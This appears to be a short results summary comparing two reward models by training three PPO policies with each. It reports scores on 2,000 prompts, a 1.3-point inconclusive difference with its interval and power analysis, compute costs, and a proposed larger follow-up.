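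> We trained three PPO policies with each of two finished reward models, Old and New. All six runs started from the same checkpoint, and each used a different seed. On 2,000 fixed prompts, the final checkpoints scored 61.2%, 62.5% and 61.7% with Old and 63.0%, 62.3% and 64.0% with New. New's average lead was 1.3 points (95% interval −0.4 to 3.0; planned unpaired t-test, p = 0.10). The design had 80% power to detect a difference of 2.5 points, assuming a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.8 points from ten earlier PPO runs. We cannot tell from these results which reward model is better, and a two-point advantage for New remains possible. We defined a failed run in advance as one that finished below the starting policy's 57.0%, and none did. We tuned the KL penalty with two short runs per reward model on separate prompts. Training took 240 GPU-hours, tuning 40 and evaluation 6. We did not retrain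 the reward models, so the results apply only to these two models and not to the recipes used to train them.

If it still matters whether New is two points better, the team could train four fresh policies with each reward model. That experiment would have a detectable margin of 1.9 points.
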